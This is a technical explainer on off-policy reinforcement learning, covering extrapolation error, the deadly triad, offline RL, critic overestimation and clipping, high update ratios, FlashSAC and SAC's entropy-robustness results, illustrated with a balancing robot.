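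Computing the target also introduces a mismatch in *actions*. At the 4-degree lean, the old policy might have applied a torque of 0.3, and the buffer contains the result. The current actor might draw 0.7 there. The target is then computed from the Q-value for a torque of 0.7 at 4 degrees, though the buffer may contain nothing similar. The network still outputs a number, which becomes part of the target for the well-covered torque of 0.4 at 5 degrees.

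Finally, the buffer *mixes many policies*. SAC updates its actor after every step, so a million stored transitions can come from a million slightly different policies. Saglam and colleagues object that the usual sampling treats all transitions as equally important, although some may come from a nearly random policy. The distribution of the critic's inputs also changes with the mixture, which makes the network harder to train. But if policies of different ages applied different torques at the same lean, the critic can learn what happens after torques that the current policy no longer chooses.

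### Extrapolation error and its correction

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a critic can give to state-action pairs missing from the data. The term also covers errors from having too few samples of a random event. If the robot's wheels slip on one step in fifty at a certain torque, ten stored attempts have an 82 per cent chance of containing no slip. A critic trained on ten attempts without a slip would treat the torque as safe.

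These errors can be positive or negative, but the actor is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, so it tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose a torque of 0.9 at a lean of 5 degrees throws the robot onto its back, but the critic has never been trained on this case and extrapolates a Q-value of 90, against 80 for the familiar torque of 0.4. The actor shifts towards 0.9. If the robot is still collecting data, it applies the torque and falls, and the buffer stores the fall. Later updates then lower the estimate, and the actor shifts back.

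The correction takes time. With a million stored transitions and batches of 256, a new transition is first sampled after about 3,900 updates on average. At one update per step, that is 78 seconds of running time, during which the robot may fall several more times. Each fall adds more evidence against using the torque of 0.9.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can be useful during online learning because they lead the policy to try actions whose results are unknown. For a physical robot, this means that some of the critic's errors disappear only after the robot has acted on them. Underestimates are harder to correct because the actor avoids the underestimated actions, so SAC tries them only when its random sampling happens to select them.

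### What happens without new data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens when a learner can't try its own actions. They trained DDPG on a simulated one-legged hopper, using only data that another DDPG policy had collected. The learner never acted in the simulator except for evaluation. They used three data sets:

- **Final buffer:** all the transitions from a training run of a million steps, with strong exploration noise to cover many states and actions.
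- **Concurrent:** the growing buffer of a policy still in training. That policy and the second learner trained on the same data at the same time.
- **Imitation:** a million transitions from a policy that had already finished training.

In all three tests, the agent that learned only from another policy's data did much worse than that policy. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable despite the buffer's wide coverage. With the expert data, it failed to learn and soon chose actions the expert had never taken, because the critic overestimated their value.

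In the concurrent test, which is the most informative, both learners used the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large performance gap in every trial. Value estimates were stable for the learner that collected the data but diverged for the other. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to start the failure. Only the learner that controlled the hopper could correct its errors by acting on them.

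*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later reported a similar result on Atari games. Existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than both that policy and a DQN that collected its own data. The highest-scoring algorithms also had stable value estimates.

### The two-state example and the deadly triad

A diverging critic is worse than one that is merely wrong, since its errors keep growing. A standard example with two states and a single weight $w$ shows how this can happen. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The critic multiplies $w$ by a feature, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so its estimates are $w$ and $2w$. Both would be correct if $w = 0$.

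Lecture slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, use a starting weight of 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. If the algorithm updates only the first state, each update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0 + 0.99\times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

At the start, the estimate for the first state is 10 and its target is 19.8. The update raises the weight to 10.98, which brings the estimate closer to the old target. But the estimate for the second state also rises, from 20 to 21.96, which raises the target to 21.74. The gap between the first state's estimate and its target has grown from 9.8 to 10.76. After 100 updates, the weight is about 115,000.

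Updating the second state would counter this. If the episode ends there, the target is 0 and one update multiplies the weight by 0.6. An on-policy learner updates the two states equally often, so each pair of updates multiplies the weight by 0.66 and the estimates shrink to zero. One update of the second state offsets at most five updates of the first. Whether the critic converges therefore depends on how often each state appears in its training data.

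Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination behind this failure the *deadly triad*: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example:

- Without function approximation, each state has its own entry in a table. The first estimate would rise to 19.8 and stop, since updating it wouldn't change the second. It would still be wrong, but it wouldn't grow any further.
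- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0, and every update would multiply the weight by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the second state would get its share of the updates.

The survey chapter *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives another two-state example, with 99 per cent of the data in one state. The correct weight of zero is a repelling equilibrium, so even the slightest error grows. According to the lecture note, errors can grow in the same way when economists estimate models of human choices from expert data, because the data come from the expert's own choices while the updates bootstrap along the path of a policy that always picks a fixed reference action.

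SAC combines all three parts of the triad, so its value estimates could diverge. The best evidence on how often this happens in deep learning comes from DQN. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained 336 DQN variants on each of 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between -1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted any run with a larger estimate as "soft divergence".

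With plain Q-learning, 61 per cent of the runs diverged in this sense. Estimates often climbed above a million, but they usually came back below 100, and none grew without limit. The variants that took their targets from a separate target network, as SAC does, were the most stable. In the two-state example, however, target networks only slow the growth.

Soft divergence was also less common with multi-step targets, which rely less on bootstrapping. These targets had no importance weights, however, so the influence of the old policy's actions was another source of error. Larger networks made soft divergence more common, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected. Sampling that strongly favoured transitions with large errors also made it more common, because it moved the training data further from the policy's own experience.

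A wrong value estimate can do damage even if the critic later corrects it, because the actor trains on it in the meantime. In a simulator this wastes training time, but a physical robot may fall before the estimate recovers.

### Failure without bootstrapping

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the deadly triad explains the failures that Fujimoto and colleagues found, and concluded that bootstrapping was not the main cause. They trained pairs of networks on Atari games, using a version of DQN that reduces overestimation. The active learner played the game, and the passive learner trained on exactly the same batches in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random initial weights, but the passive learner generally did much worse.

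Ostrovski and colleagues then gave the passive learner the active learner's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own errors. This stopped it from overestimating values relative to the active learner, but its scores improved only a little. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem without causing it, and that the main cause is that a neural network extrapolates badly to actions that are rare in the data. Across all 57 games, the two learners' preferred actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

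In another experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained network. The original stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. When they instead trained the copy on a frozen replay buffer, which contained data from many earlier policies, its performance declined similarly but more slowly.

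The copy failed even when it was trained only to predict the existing policy's returns, without bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for the actions this policy usually took, but some were too high for rare actions, and a policy that picks the highest estimate will pick those actions. A low critic loss on the stored data therefore doesn't show that the actor can safely follow the critic.

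More training on the same data made the passive learner worse, so a lack of updates did not cause the gap. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of each batch came from the passive learner's own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent.

It is uncertain how far this applies to SAC. In the Atari games, a small error can switch the policy to a completely different action, while SAC's actor changes gradually by following the critic's gradient. SAC also samples torques around its mean, which gives the critic data on nearby actions. Ostrovski and colleagues found that more random data collection narrowed the gap between active and passive learners. However, DDPG's actor also changes gradually, and it failed on the Hopper task in Fujimoto's experiments even with noisy data. Islam and colleagues tested SAC, DDPG and TD3 and concluded that all three need to collect new data to perform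 well.

### How much old data to keep

The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a learner should not discard old data quickly, even if it needs new data. They trained their SAC variant, FlashSAC, for a million steps on a simulated robot hand that turns a cube, and kept all the transitions. They then ran the final policy for another million steps and compared the two data sets. In plots of finger actions against the position of the cube, the replay data covered a much broader region than the data from the final policy, which were tightly concentrated.

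Kim and colleagues see this as a key reason why on-policy methods such as PPO do less well on tasks with many joints. FlashSAC clearly outperformed PPO on such tasks, but only slightly on simpler ones. The plots support the explanation only indirectly, because they compare two data sets from FlashSAC on one task rather than FlashSAC's data with PPO's. Breadth also doesn't show that the additional data are useful, since some come from poor early policies.

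Kim and colleagues also varied the buffer size on four tasks, two with robot hands and two with a walking humanoid. Performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million transitions, ten times the usual size, because training became more stable. With 50 million, learning was slower because batches contained fewer of the recent, better transitions. Given enough time, though, the largest buffer could give slightly higher final performance.

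A larger buffer helps partly because it keeps rare events for longer. A small buffer soon overwrites them, and the critic then has to extrapolate where it once had data. At fifty steps a second, a million transitions cover about five and a half hours of balancing. If the robot balances safely for six hours, new transitions will have overwritten every fall in the buffer, and nothing in the training data will keep the critic's estimates low near the tipping limit. A buffer of 10 million would keep each fall for about 56 hours.

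The best buffer size also depends on how many robots supply the data. FlashSAC collects from 1,024 simulated robots at once, so 10 million transitions contain fewer than 10,000 steps from each. It makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, in batches of 2,048. With a full buffer, each transition contributes to four updates on average, compared with 256 in the original SAC. The best buffer size in this set-up may not be best for a single physical robot that reuses its data far more often.

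### Learning from fixed data

Sometimes new data are too dangerous or expensive to collect. A hospital can't let a half-trained policy choose treatments, and a company with years of driving records may not want to test one on the road. *Offline reinforcement learning*, also called batch reinforcement learning, trains a policy only on data that have already been collected. Since the policy's actions can't be tried during training to correct the critic's errors, most methods limit the actions the policy can choose or the values the critic can give them.

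Fujimoto and colleagues took the first approach with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model to propose actions similar to those in the data for a given state. A second network can adjust each proposal within a small range, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest Q-value. In the balancing example, the model might propose torques between 0.3 and 0.5 at a lean of 5 degrees, so the critic's overestimate for 0.9 would not affect the choice of action. BCQ resembles plain imitation when it uses a single proposal with no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the adjustment range grow.

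In all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had supplied the data, and its value estimates were stable. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the expert data. In an additional test, BCQ clearly outperformed a demonstrator that chose random actions 30 per cent of the time and added noise to the rest. They also proved that a simplified version of BCQ learns a policy at least as good as the one that supplied the data, starting from any state in the data. The proof requires a finite number of states and no randomness in the environment, so it doesn't cover a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

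A simpler way to keep SAC near the data is to add an imitation term to the actor's objective, as Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, do:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\left(Q(s,b) - \alpha\log\pi(b|s)\right)\right]$$

Here $a$ is the stored action and $b$ is a new action sampled from the actor. The first term trains the actor to make the stored action likely, and the rest is SAC's usual objective. A small $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to the data, whereas a large one gives the critic more influence.

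Other methods train the critic to penalise unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy might choose and raises those of actions in the data. For the balancing robot, it could lower the estimated Q-value of a torque of 0.9 from 90 to below 80, the estimate for the familiar torque. The actor would then learn to prefer the familiar torque, although CQL does not forbid 0.9. But if a torque of 0.9 were really better, the robot would be unlikely to learn this with either BCQ or CQL. A third group of methods lowers the values of actions about which the critic is uncertain, but reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get from neural networks.

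### When a policy trained offline resumes learning

A policy trained offline can often still improve with new experience, but loading its actor and critic into ordinary SAC and continuing online can make it worse at first. When Yu and Zhang did this with a policy for the simulated hopper, trained with the imitation term above, its score dropped sharply before recovering. On a real machine, the drop would happen during operation, to a policy that had been working well. Yu and Zhang call such a drop unacceptable in applications such as medical treatment and autonomous driving.

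To find the cause, they froze the critic after offline training and updated only the actor, using states from a different data set collected with random actions. The policy still got worse, even though the hopper collected no new data. The old critic was therefore enough to make the policy worse once the updates included unfamiliar states. Performance also fell after offline training with CQL, and it fell even more steeply with AWAC, another method, which keeps the policy near the data.

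Offline training protected the actor from the critic's errors but did not correct those errors. Switching to ordinary SAC removes that protection, so the actor can again move towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. New data should eventually correct the critic, but only after the policy has tried some of those actions.

Yu and Zhang's solution is to discard the offline critic and build a new one from the actor. In SAC, the ideal policy is a Boltzmann distribution of the Q-values, so one can also work backwards from a policy to Q-values that would produce it. With the temperature initially at 1, they set

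$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi_0(a|s) + Z(s)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the offline policy and $Z(s)$ is a baseline fitted to the offline data. Suppose the offline policy draws torques with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring the squashing, the new critic rates a torque of 0.9 at 12.5 points below 0.4. At the start of online learning, the actor already matches the critic and has no reason to change. The critic can then depart from this formula as new data arrive.

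When Yu and Zhang repeated the actor-only test with the new critic, the policies kept their offline scores on most tasks. The hopper's score still fell after CQL training, but much more slowly. Some other methods keep the old critic and train it alone for a while before changing the actor. Others give priority to stored transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour, but they need the offline data during online learning, which privacy rules may prevent. Yu and Zhang's method does not need the data at that stage, but it assumes that the offline policy is trustworthy. In a state that the data never covered, the new critic initially assigns the highest value to whatever torque that policy produces.

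## Errors in the critic and how they are contained

Gaps in the data cause errors in the critic, but a neural network also makes small errors where it has plenty of data. The actor favours actions with high value estimates, so even errors that average zero push those estimates upwards.

### How small errors become large ones

Suppose ten torques are all worth 80 points in some state, and the critic's estimates differ from 80 by independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten is 81.54 on average. An algorithm that builds its targets from the largest estimate, as DQN does, therefore sets them an average of 1.54 points too high. This upward error is called *overestimation bias*.

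Bootstrapping then makes the error accumulate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, show that a critic actually estimates

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\right]$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error that training has left in the Bellman equation at step $i$. These errors add up over future steps just as rewards do. If every backup is 0.1 points too high, the estimate ends up $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points too high. It takes about 69 backups to get halfway there. For a balancing robot that never falls, whose true return is 100, the final error is a tenth of the value.

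SAC's actor moves a little way along the critic's gradient instead of comparing ten torques and taking the best. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that for a deterministic actor this is enough to cause overestimation, provided that the critic isn't already too low on average. Suppose the best torque at a lean of 5 degrees is 0.4, and the true value of a torque $a$ is $80 - 2.5(a-0.4)^2$. The critic correctly gives 80 at 0.4, but its slope is wrong by 1 point per unit of torque. The actor settles at 0.6 if the slope is too high and at 0.2 if it is too low. At both torques the estimate is 80.1 and the true value is 79.9, so a critic that was exactly right at the old torque is 0.2 points too high at the new one.

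To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots and compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high. In another test, on the one-legged hopper, they varied how quickly the target networks updated. With a fixed policy, the values settled at similar levels at every speed, even with no delay. When the policy was learning from the critic, the values diverged wildly if the target networks updated quickly. The divergence therefore came from training the policy and critic together, because a poor critic makes the policy worse, which in turn makes the value estimates worse.

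### Taking the smaller of two estimates

TD3 reduces overestimation with *clipped double Q-learning*, which computes the target from the smaller of two critics' estimates, as SAC also does. The critics start from different random weights, and an action's target is too high only if both overestimate its value. Fujimoto and colleagues first tried two milder remedies. One used the current policy to choose the action and the target critic to evaluate it, but the current and target networks were too similar for this to help much. The other used two actors and two critics, with each critic supplying the other's targets. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the critics still shared a replay buffer and were trained on each other's estimates.

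Clipping has a price. The smaller of two unbiased estimates with unit noise is on average 0.56 too low. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low depends on how strongly the actor exploits the critic's errors. For the ten equally good torques above, the average errors are:

| Estimate used | Torque picked at random | Torque with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0 | +1.54 |
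| Average of two critics | 0 | +1.09 |
| Smaller of two critics | -0.56 | +0.67 |

Clipping more than halves the overestimation in the worst case, and causes underestimation when the actor hardly exploits the errors. These figures assume that the two critics' errors are independent, but real critics share their training data, so a second critic helps less.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, since the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. Clipping can also make the policy more cautious, because it lowers noisier value estimates more. If the noise in a rarely visited state's estimates has a standard deviation of 8 points, the clipped value is on average 4.5 points too low, and the actor tends to avoid actions that lead there.

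"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested each part of TD3 on four simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps each. Removing clipping, which uses the lower of two critics' value estimates, cut the average return on Ant from 4,185 to 850 and reduced returns on the two-legged walker and the hopper by more than 40 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. Adding only clipping to a tuned version of DDPG raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470. The Ant result may explain why the deterministic version of SAC, which had two critics, learned that task in the 2018 tests when DDPG could not.

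### What goes wrong with more updates

Ordinary SAC makes one update per step, and raising this update-to-data ratio to 20 or 32 often makes the policy worse. A higher ratio is meant to extract more learning from each transition, since collecting transitions on a real robot takes time and wears the hardware.

One reason is that the critic's values diverge. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, using a simulated finger that has to spin an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, trained SAC on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, and then continued with normal training, with five runs per setting. Rewards were between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so apart from the entropy terms no value should have exceeded 100. The estimates started out reasonable but then rose drastically, even for the transitions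 in the training data. The more updates SAC had made at the start, the longer it took to begin improving afterwards, because it first had to unlearn the inflated values.

Hussing and colleagues suspected that the divergence began with unfamiliar actions. When they added an imitation term that kept the actor close to the stored actions, the values still rose, but much less. They think the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, then amplified the errors. The values also diverged during ordinary training on a simulated running humanoid with 32 updates per step, and this happened at arbitrary times, not only at the start.

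Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation for such failures in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the networks overfit their earliest data and then fail to learn from later experience, which they call the primacy bias. In their test, SAC collected 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot, equivalent to two seconds of experience for the balancing robot, and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The policy still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

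The new data could have been the problem, since a bad policy visits few useful states. To check this, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on the same robot with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new copy of SAC with random initial weights. Over ten runs, the new copy improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data were good enough, but the old networks had lost the ability to learn from them, a problem known as *plasticity loss*. This does not contradict the poor performance of Ostrovski's passive learners, because the new copy, unlike them, could also collect its own data.

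Hussing and colleagues dispute the overfitting explanation. An overfitted critic should be accurate on its training data, but theirs was badly wrong even on that data. Their policies also recovered eventually, given enough new data. In some runs, though, the values suddenly dropped and the network's internal features collapsed into fewer dimensions. Only some of these networks recovered, so divergence may itself be one cause of plasticity loss. The two groups used different tasks and different amounts of early data, so it is hard to say how much of the damage is due to overfitting.

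### Resets, ensembles and normalization

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to give all of SAC's networks new random weights every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, this raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) from 501 to 656. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them), and both means were obtained using the best update ratio and target length for each method. Performance dropped sharply after a reset but recovered within a few thousand steps, because the new networks could learn from all the old data.

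Such drops are harmless in a simulator, but the balancing robot would get an untrained policy every 67 minutes and might fall repeatedly for a minute or more before recovering. Resets also depend on the policy having already collected useful data. On tasks with a simulated dog, where ordinary SAC learns almost nothing, Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random actions.

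An ensemble of critics avoids these interruptions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, introduced REDQ, which can train SAC with ten critics and 20 updates per step. For each update, it picks two of the ten critics at random and computes the target from the smaller of their estimates. All ten critics train towards this target, and the actor trains on the average of their estimates. In a simplified tabular setting, Chen and colleagues proved that the average bias added by an update depends only on how many critics enter the minimum, not on the size of the ensemble. A designer can therefore set the degree of pessimism by choosing how many critics enter the minimum, and reduce random variation by enlarging the ensemble.

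"Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning" compared REDQ with ordinary SAC and with an ensemble that averages its critics without taking a minimum, all at 20 updates per step. It measured the difference between the critic's estimate and the actual return for the states and actions that each policy visited. On Ant, SAC's average error fluctuated during training, and its errors varied widely across states and actions. REDQ's estimates were slightly too low for most of training, but by nearly the same amount everywhere. Such an even error does little harm because the actor only compares torques.

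REDQ learned much faster than standard SAC on four simulated robots and did slightly better overall than a leading method that learns a model of the robot's dynamics. But it needs much more computation. At fifty steps per second, the balancing robot would need 10,000 critic updates per second with REDQ, compared with 100 with SAC.

Hussing and colleagues instead changed the critic's architecture. The last layer of a critic multiplies a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$ by a weight vector $w$. They first divide the features by their length:

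$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |Q(s,a)| \le \lVert w\rVert$$

Normalizing the features makes the size of the critic's value estimates depend only on the last layer, so an unfamiliar action can no longer produce a huge estimate through huge features. This one-line change prevented divergence in the test with the simulated finger. On 15 control tasks, eight updates per step with normalization gave about the same average score as 32 updates with resets. On the dog tasks, the normalized critic performed very well with one update per step, so divergence had been a major obstacle even at SAC's usual ratio.

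However, the normalized version performed slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at eight. Resetting only the actor recovered a good part of the lost performance, so some of the remaining problems must lie outside the critic.

### Limiting weights, features and gradients together

More recent designs apply such limits throughout the network. CrossQ (2024) uses *batch normalization*, which rescales each internal signal by its average and spread over the current batch. It sends the current and next state-action pairs through the critic in one batch, because their averages differ and separate passes would rescale the two sides of the Bellman equation differently. SimbaV2 (2025) keeps the network's weight vectors at a fixed length, so training can change only their direction. It also predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single value. XQC (2026) combines both ideas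 with batch normalization to make the critic's loss easier to optimize.

FlashSAC builds on all three. It limits the critic in several ways:

- **Features:** Batch normalization comes before each nonlinear step. A further normalization after the last block fixes the size of each sample's feature vector, so unfamiliar inputs can't produce very large signals.
- **Weights:** After each update, the algorithm rescales every weight vector to length one.
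- **Values:** The critic assigns probabilities to 101 possible returns between -5 and 5. The estimate is their weighted average, so it can't leave this range.
- **Gradients:** Shortcut connections around each block keep the gradients stable, and the limits on weights and features help to stop them growing.

Rewards have to be scaled to fit the fixed range. Kim and colleagues divide each reward by

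$$\max\left(\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \epsilon},\; G_{\max}^{\text{seen}}/5\right)$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of the discounted returns so far, $G_{\max}^{\text{seen}}$ is the largest return so far in absolute size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the balancing robot's returns have a standard deviation of 25 and a maximum of 100, the divisor is 25. In the original units, no estimate can then exceed 125. Runaway values in the millions, like those in the early DQN experiments, are impossible.

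These limits allow FlashSAC to use a larger network, with 2.5 million parameters compared with 0.2 to 0.5 million in typical off-policy methods. It needs few updates because each one uses a large batch, and fewer updates give errors less opportunity to compound through bootstrapping. The paper gives two updates per 2,048 new transitions in its list of settings, but two per 1,024 in its text. FlashSAC keeps SAC's two critics and the clipped target. For exploration, it targets a standard deviation of 0.15 per action dimension and often holds the same random noise for several steps, so that a push lasts long enough to move a heavy limb.

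Kim and colleagues tested the architecture by adding its parts one at a time to a plain network, on the same four tasks they had used to test buffer sizes. As they added parts, the sizes of the weights, features and gradients stayed bounded and the scores improved. The *condition number* of the loss, which compares its steepest and flattest directions, also fell with every addition. When this number is high, a step size that suits one direction is badly wrong for another.

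Weight normalization brought only a modest gain, but Kim and colleagues kept it because it helped when data were scarce. They tested the parts in only one order, so the gain from each may depend on the parts already present. They tracked stability and score in the ablation but, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not compare the critic's estimates with actual returns.

### FlashSAC against PPO

Kim and colleagues report results on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators. By their count, PPO was a baseline on 65 of them, but not on eight further tasks with camera images. On 25 tasks in fast parallel simulators, FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, which took about three times as much computation. Their scores were close on the 15 simpler tasks, which used grippers and four-legged robots. FlashSAC reached clearly higher scores in less time on the ten harder tasks, which used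 robot hands and humanoids. PPO did poorly on the 40 tasks with only one simulated robot at a time, even with four times as many steps, because it can't reuse data.

FlashSAC used almost the same settings throughout the parallel tasks, while the baselines had settings tuned for each task, so tuning is unlikely to explain its lead. However, Kim and colleagues took some of the baseline results from earlier publications. Three of the 13 authors, including one of the two lead authors, also have an interest in the outcome because they work at Holiday Robotics, a robotics company.

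Independent evidence on FlashSAC is still limited. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at three universities, used it as the baseline in a study of 67 tasks. Their runs show that another group can train FlashSAC on a wide range of robots, but they were developing a rival method and included PPO in only one comparison, on a walking humanoid. They also found that FlashSAC did badly when a simulated humanoid had to carry a box, succeeding 19.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for their own version.

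Other groups have adopted FlashSAC without testing its lead over PPO. The training framework *UniLab* (2026) includes it, and *PolicyIK* (2026) uses it to train a physical arm. *FlashDexRetarget* (2026) applies it to simulated hands with many different objects. Because the states vary more, it uses a buffer five times as large and a critic four times as wide.

Comparisons between plain SAC and PPO give mixed results. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), SAC reached its targets in 78.6 per cent of attempts on a simulated two-armed space robot and PPO in 7.4 per cent, over five random seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that the two performed comparably on four tasks, but SAC took about three times as long to train. The advantage of off-policy learning therefore seems to depend heavily on the task, as FlashSAC's own results also suggest.

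### The disagreement over clipping

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) developed FastSAC, another fast version of SAC, and found that averaging the two critics worked better than taking the minimum. FlashSAC, published the following year, nevertheless takes the minimum.

The published evidence for averaging in FastSAC comes from one task, a simulated humanoid on rough ground. FastSAC also uses *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals within each sample, and Seo and colleagues cite earlier work in which clipping was harmful when combined with it. This is plausible because normalization already limits some of the overestimation that clipping was meant to correct. If little overestimation remains, clipping mostly adds its downward bias of 0.56 standard deviations.

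Wu and colleagues propose that the best choice depends on the amount of data. With thousands of robots in parallel, the buffer covers most of the actions the policy might choose, so the critic has to extrapolate less. In this setting, they removed the second critic and the weight normalization from FlashSAC and gave newer transitions more weight. This version did best on tasks with robot arms and hands. But on rough ground, with the same model of humanoid that Seo and colleagues used, it was less consistent than the versions with two critics and clipping. The results don't directly contradict each other, since an average of two critics is less noisy than a single one.

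Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the second critic for tasks with less data, but they tested the single critic only in the parallel simulators. The case for clipping with scarce data therefore rests mainly on older results, such as the large drop in performance on Ant when Fujimoto and colleagues removed clipping from TD3. Hussing and colleagues also tried a single critic with normalized features. It escaped a poor solution on one hopper task and did better there than resets, but learning became unstable in some other environments. They concluded that normalization and clipping address different errors, so one can't always replace the other.

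Averaging the critics removes the penalty for states where they disagree, which are often the unfamiliar ones. A method could therefore score higher on average and still make a physical robot fall more often. Seo and colleagues judged clipping by how well the humanoid followed commanded speeds, and Wu and colleagues judged it by return or success rate, but neither group reports how often falls occurred.

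### Stable values in dangerous states

A stable critic can still be badly wrong in the states where the robot is about to fall. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each update reduces the error only on its own small batch and guarantees nothing outside it. Suppose one transition in 10,000 in the buffer comes from a lean beyond 15 degrees, and the critic is 50 points too high there but only 1 point off everywhere else. The average error over the whole buffer is then 1.005 points, almost the same as if the critic were 1 point off in every state. Only about one batch in forty contains any of these dangerous transitions.

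Measuring the critic's errors along the current policy's own path doesn't reveal the problem either. Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on the states and actions that its policy visited. A robot that balances well hardly ever leans 18 degrees, so even a very large error there would barely affect the result. It leans that far only when something unusual happens, such as a hard push, and it then depends on an actor that learned from those untested values.

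Adding critics helps only if their estimates differ. REDQ's ten critics learn from the same buffer and towards the same targets, so they can all have the same error. If a rare wheel slip is missing from the buffer, every critic will rate the torque that causes it as safe, and taking the minimum will not lower the estimate.

Limiting the size of the values does not prevent this kind of error. In the FlashSAC example, no estimate could exceed 125, but the critic could still assign 90 to a torque that throws the robot onto its back. Normalization may even make the edge of the safe region harder to learn. Near the tipping point, the true value falls from about 80 to zero within a few degrees, and a network that can change its output only gradually may predict high values past the edge, especially if its data contain few falls. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that weight normalization restricts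 what a critic can fit. With small networks and plentiful data, switching it off markedly improved scores on two humanoid walking tasks. A separate cost critic, trained to predict falls instead of reward, has the same difficulty because it too can learn only from the falls still in the buffer.

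## What the entropy term does to robustness

SAC draws its torques at random during training, so the balancing robot sometimes pushes too hard or too softly and has to recover from leans that a deterministic policy would rarely produce. This practice might help it survive a push or a wet floor later, even if its critic has little data on such states. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a robustness guarantee for certain disturbances. However, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, showed that the entropy bonus can also make SAC pick an option that always fails over one that nearly always succeeds.

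### The robustness theorem

In *robust* reinforcement learning, an imagined opponent sees the policy and then changes the reward or the dynamics, within a permitted set, to minimize the return. The aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return. Eysenbach and Levine related this problem to SAC's objective for undiscounted episodes of fixed length $T$, with the temperature at 1.

Their first result covers changes to the reward. For any policy, the soft return (reward plus entropy) equals the ordinary return under the worst reward function in a certain set. That worst reward is

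$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$$

The opponent subtracts the most reward from the actions that the policy chooses most often. If the robot always draws its torque from a band 0.1 wide, the opponent subtracts 2.3 points per step. If the robot uses the full range from -1 to 1, the opponent must add 0.69 points per step. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows more generally that for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function with which maximum-entropy learning finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across the collection. But the proof builds that single function from the log-probabilities of the policy it is meant to find.

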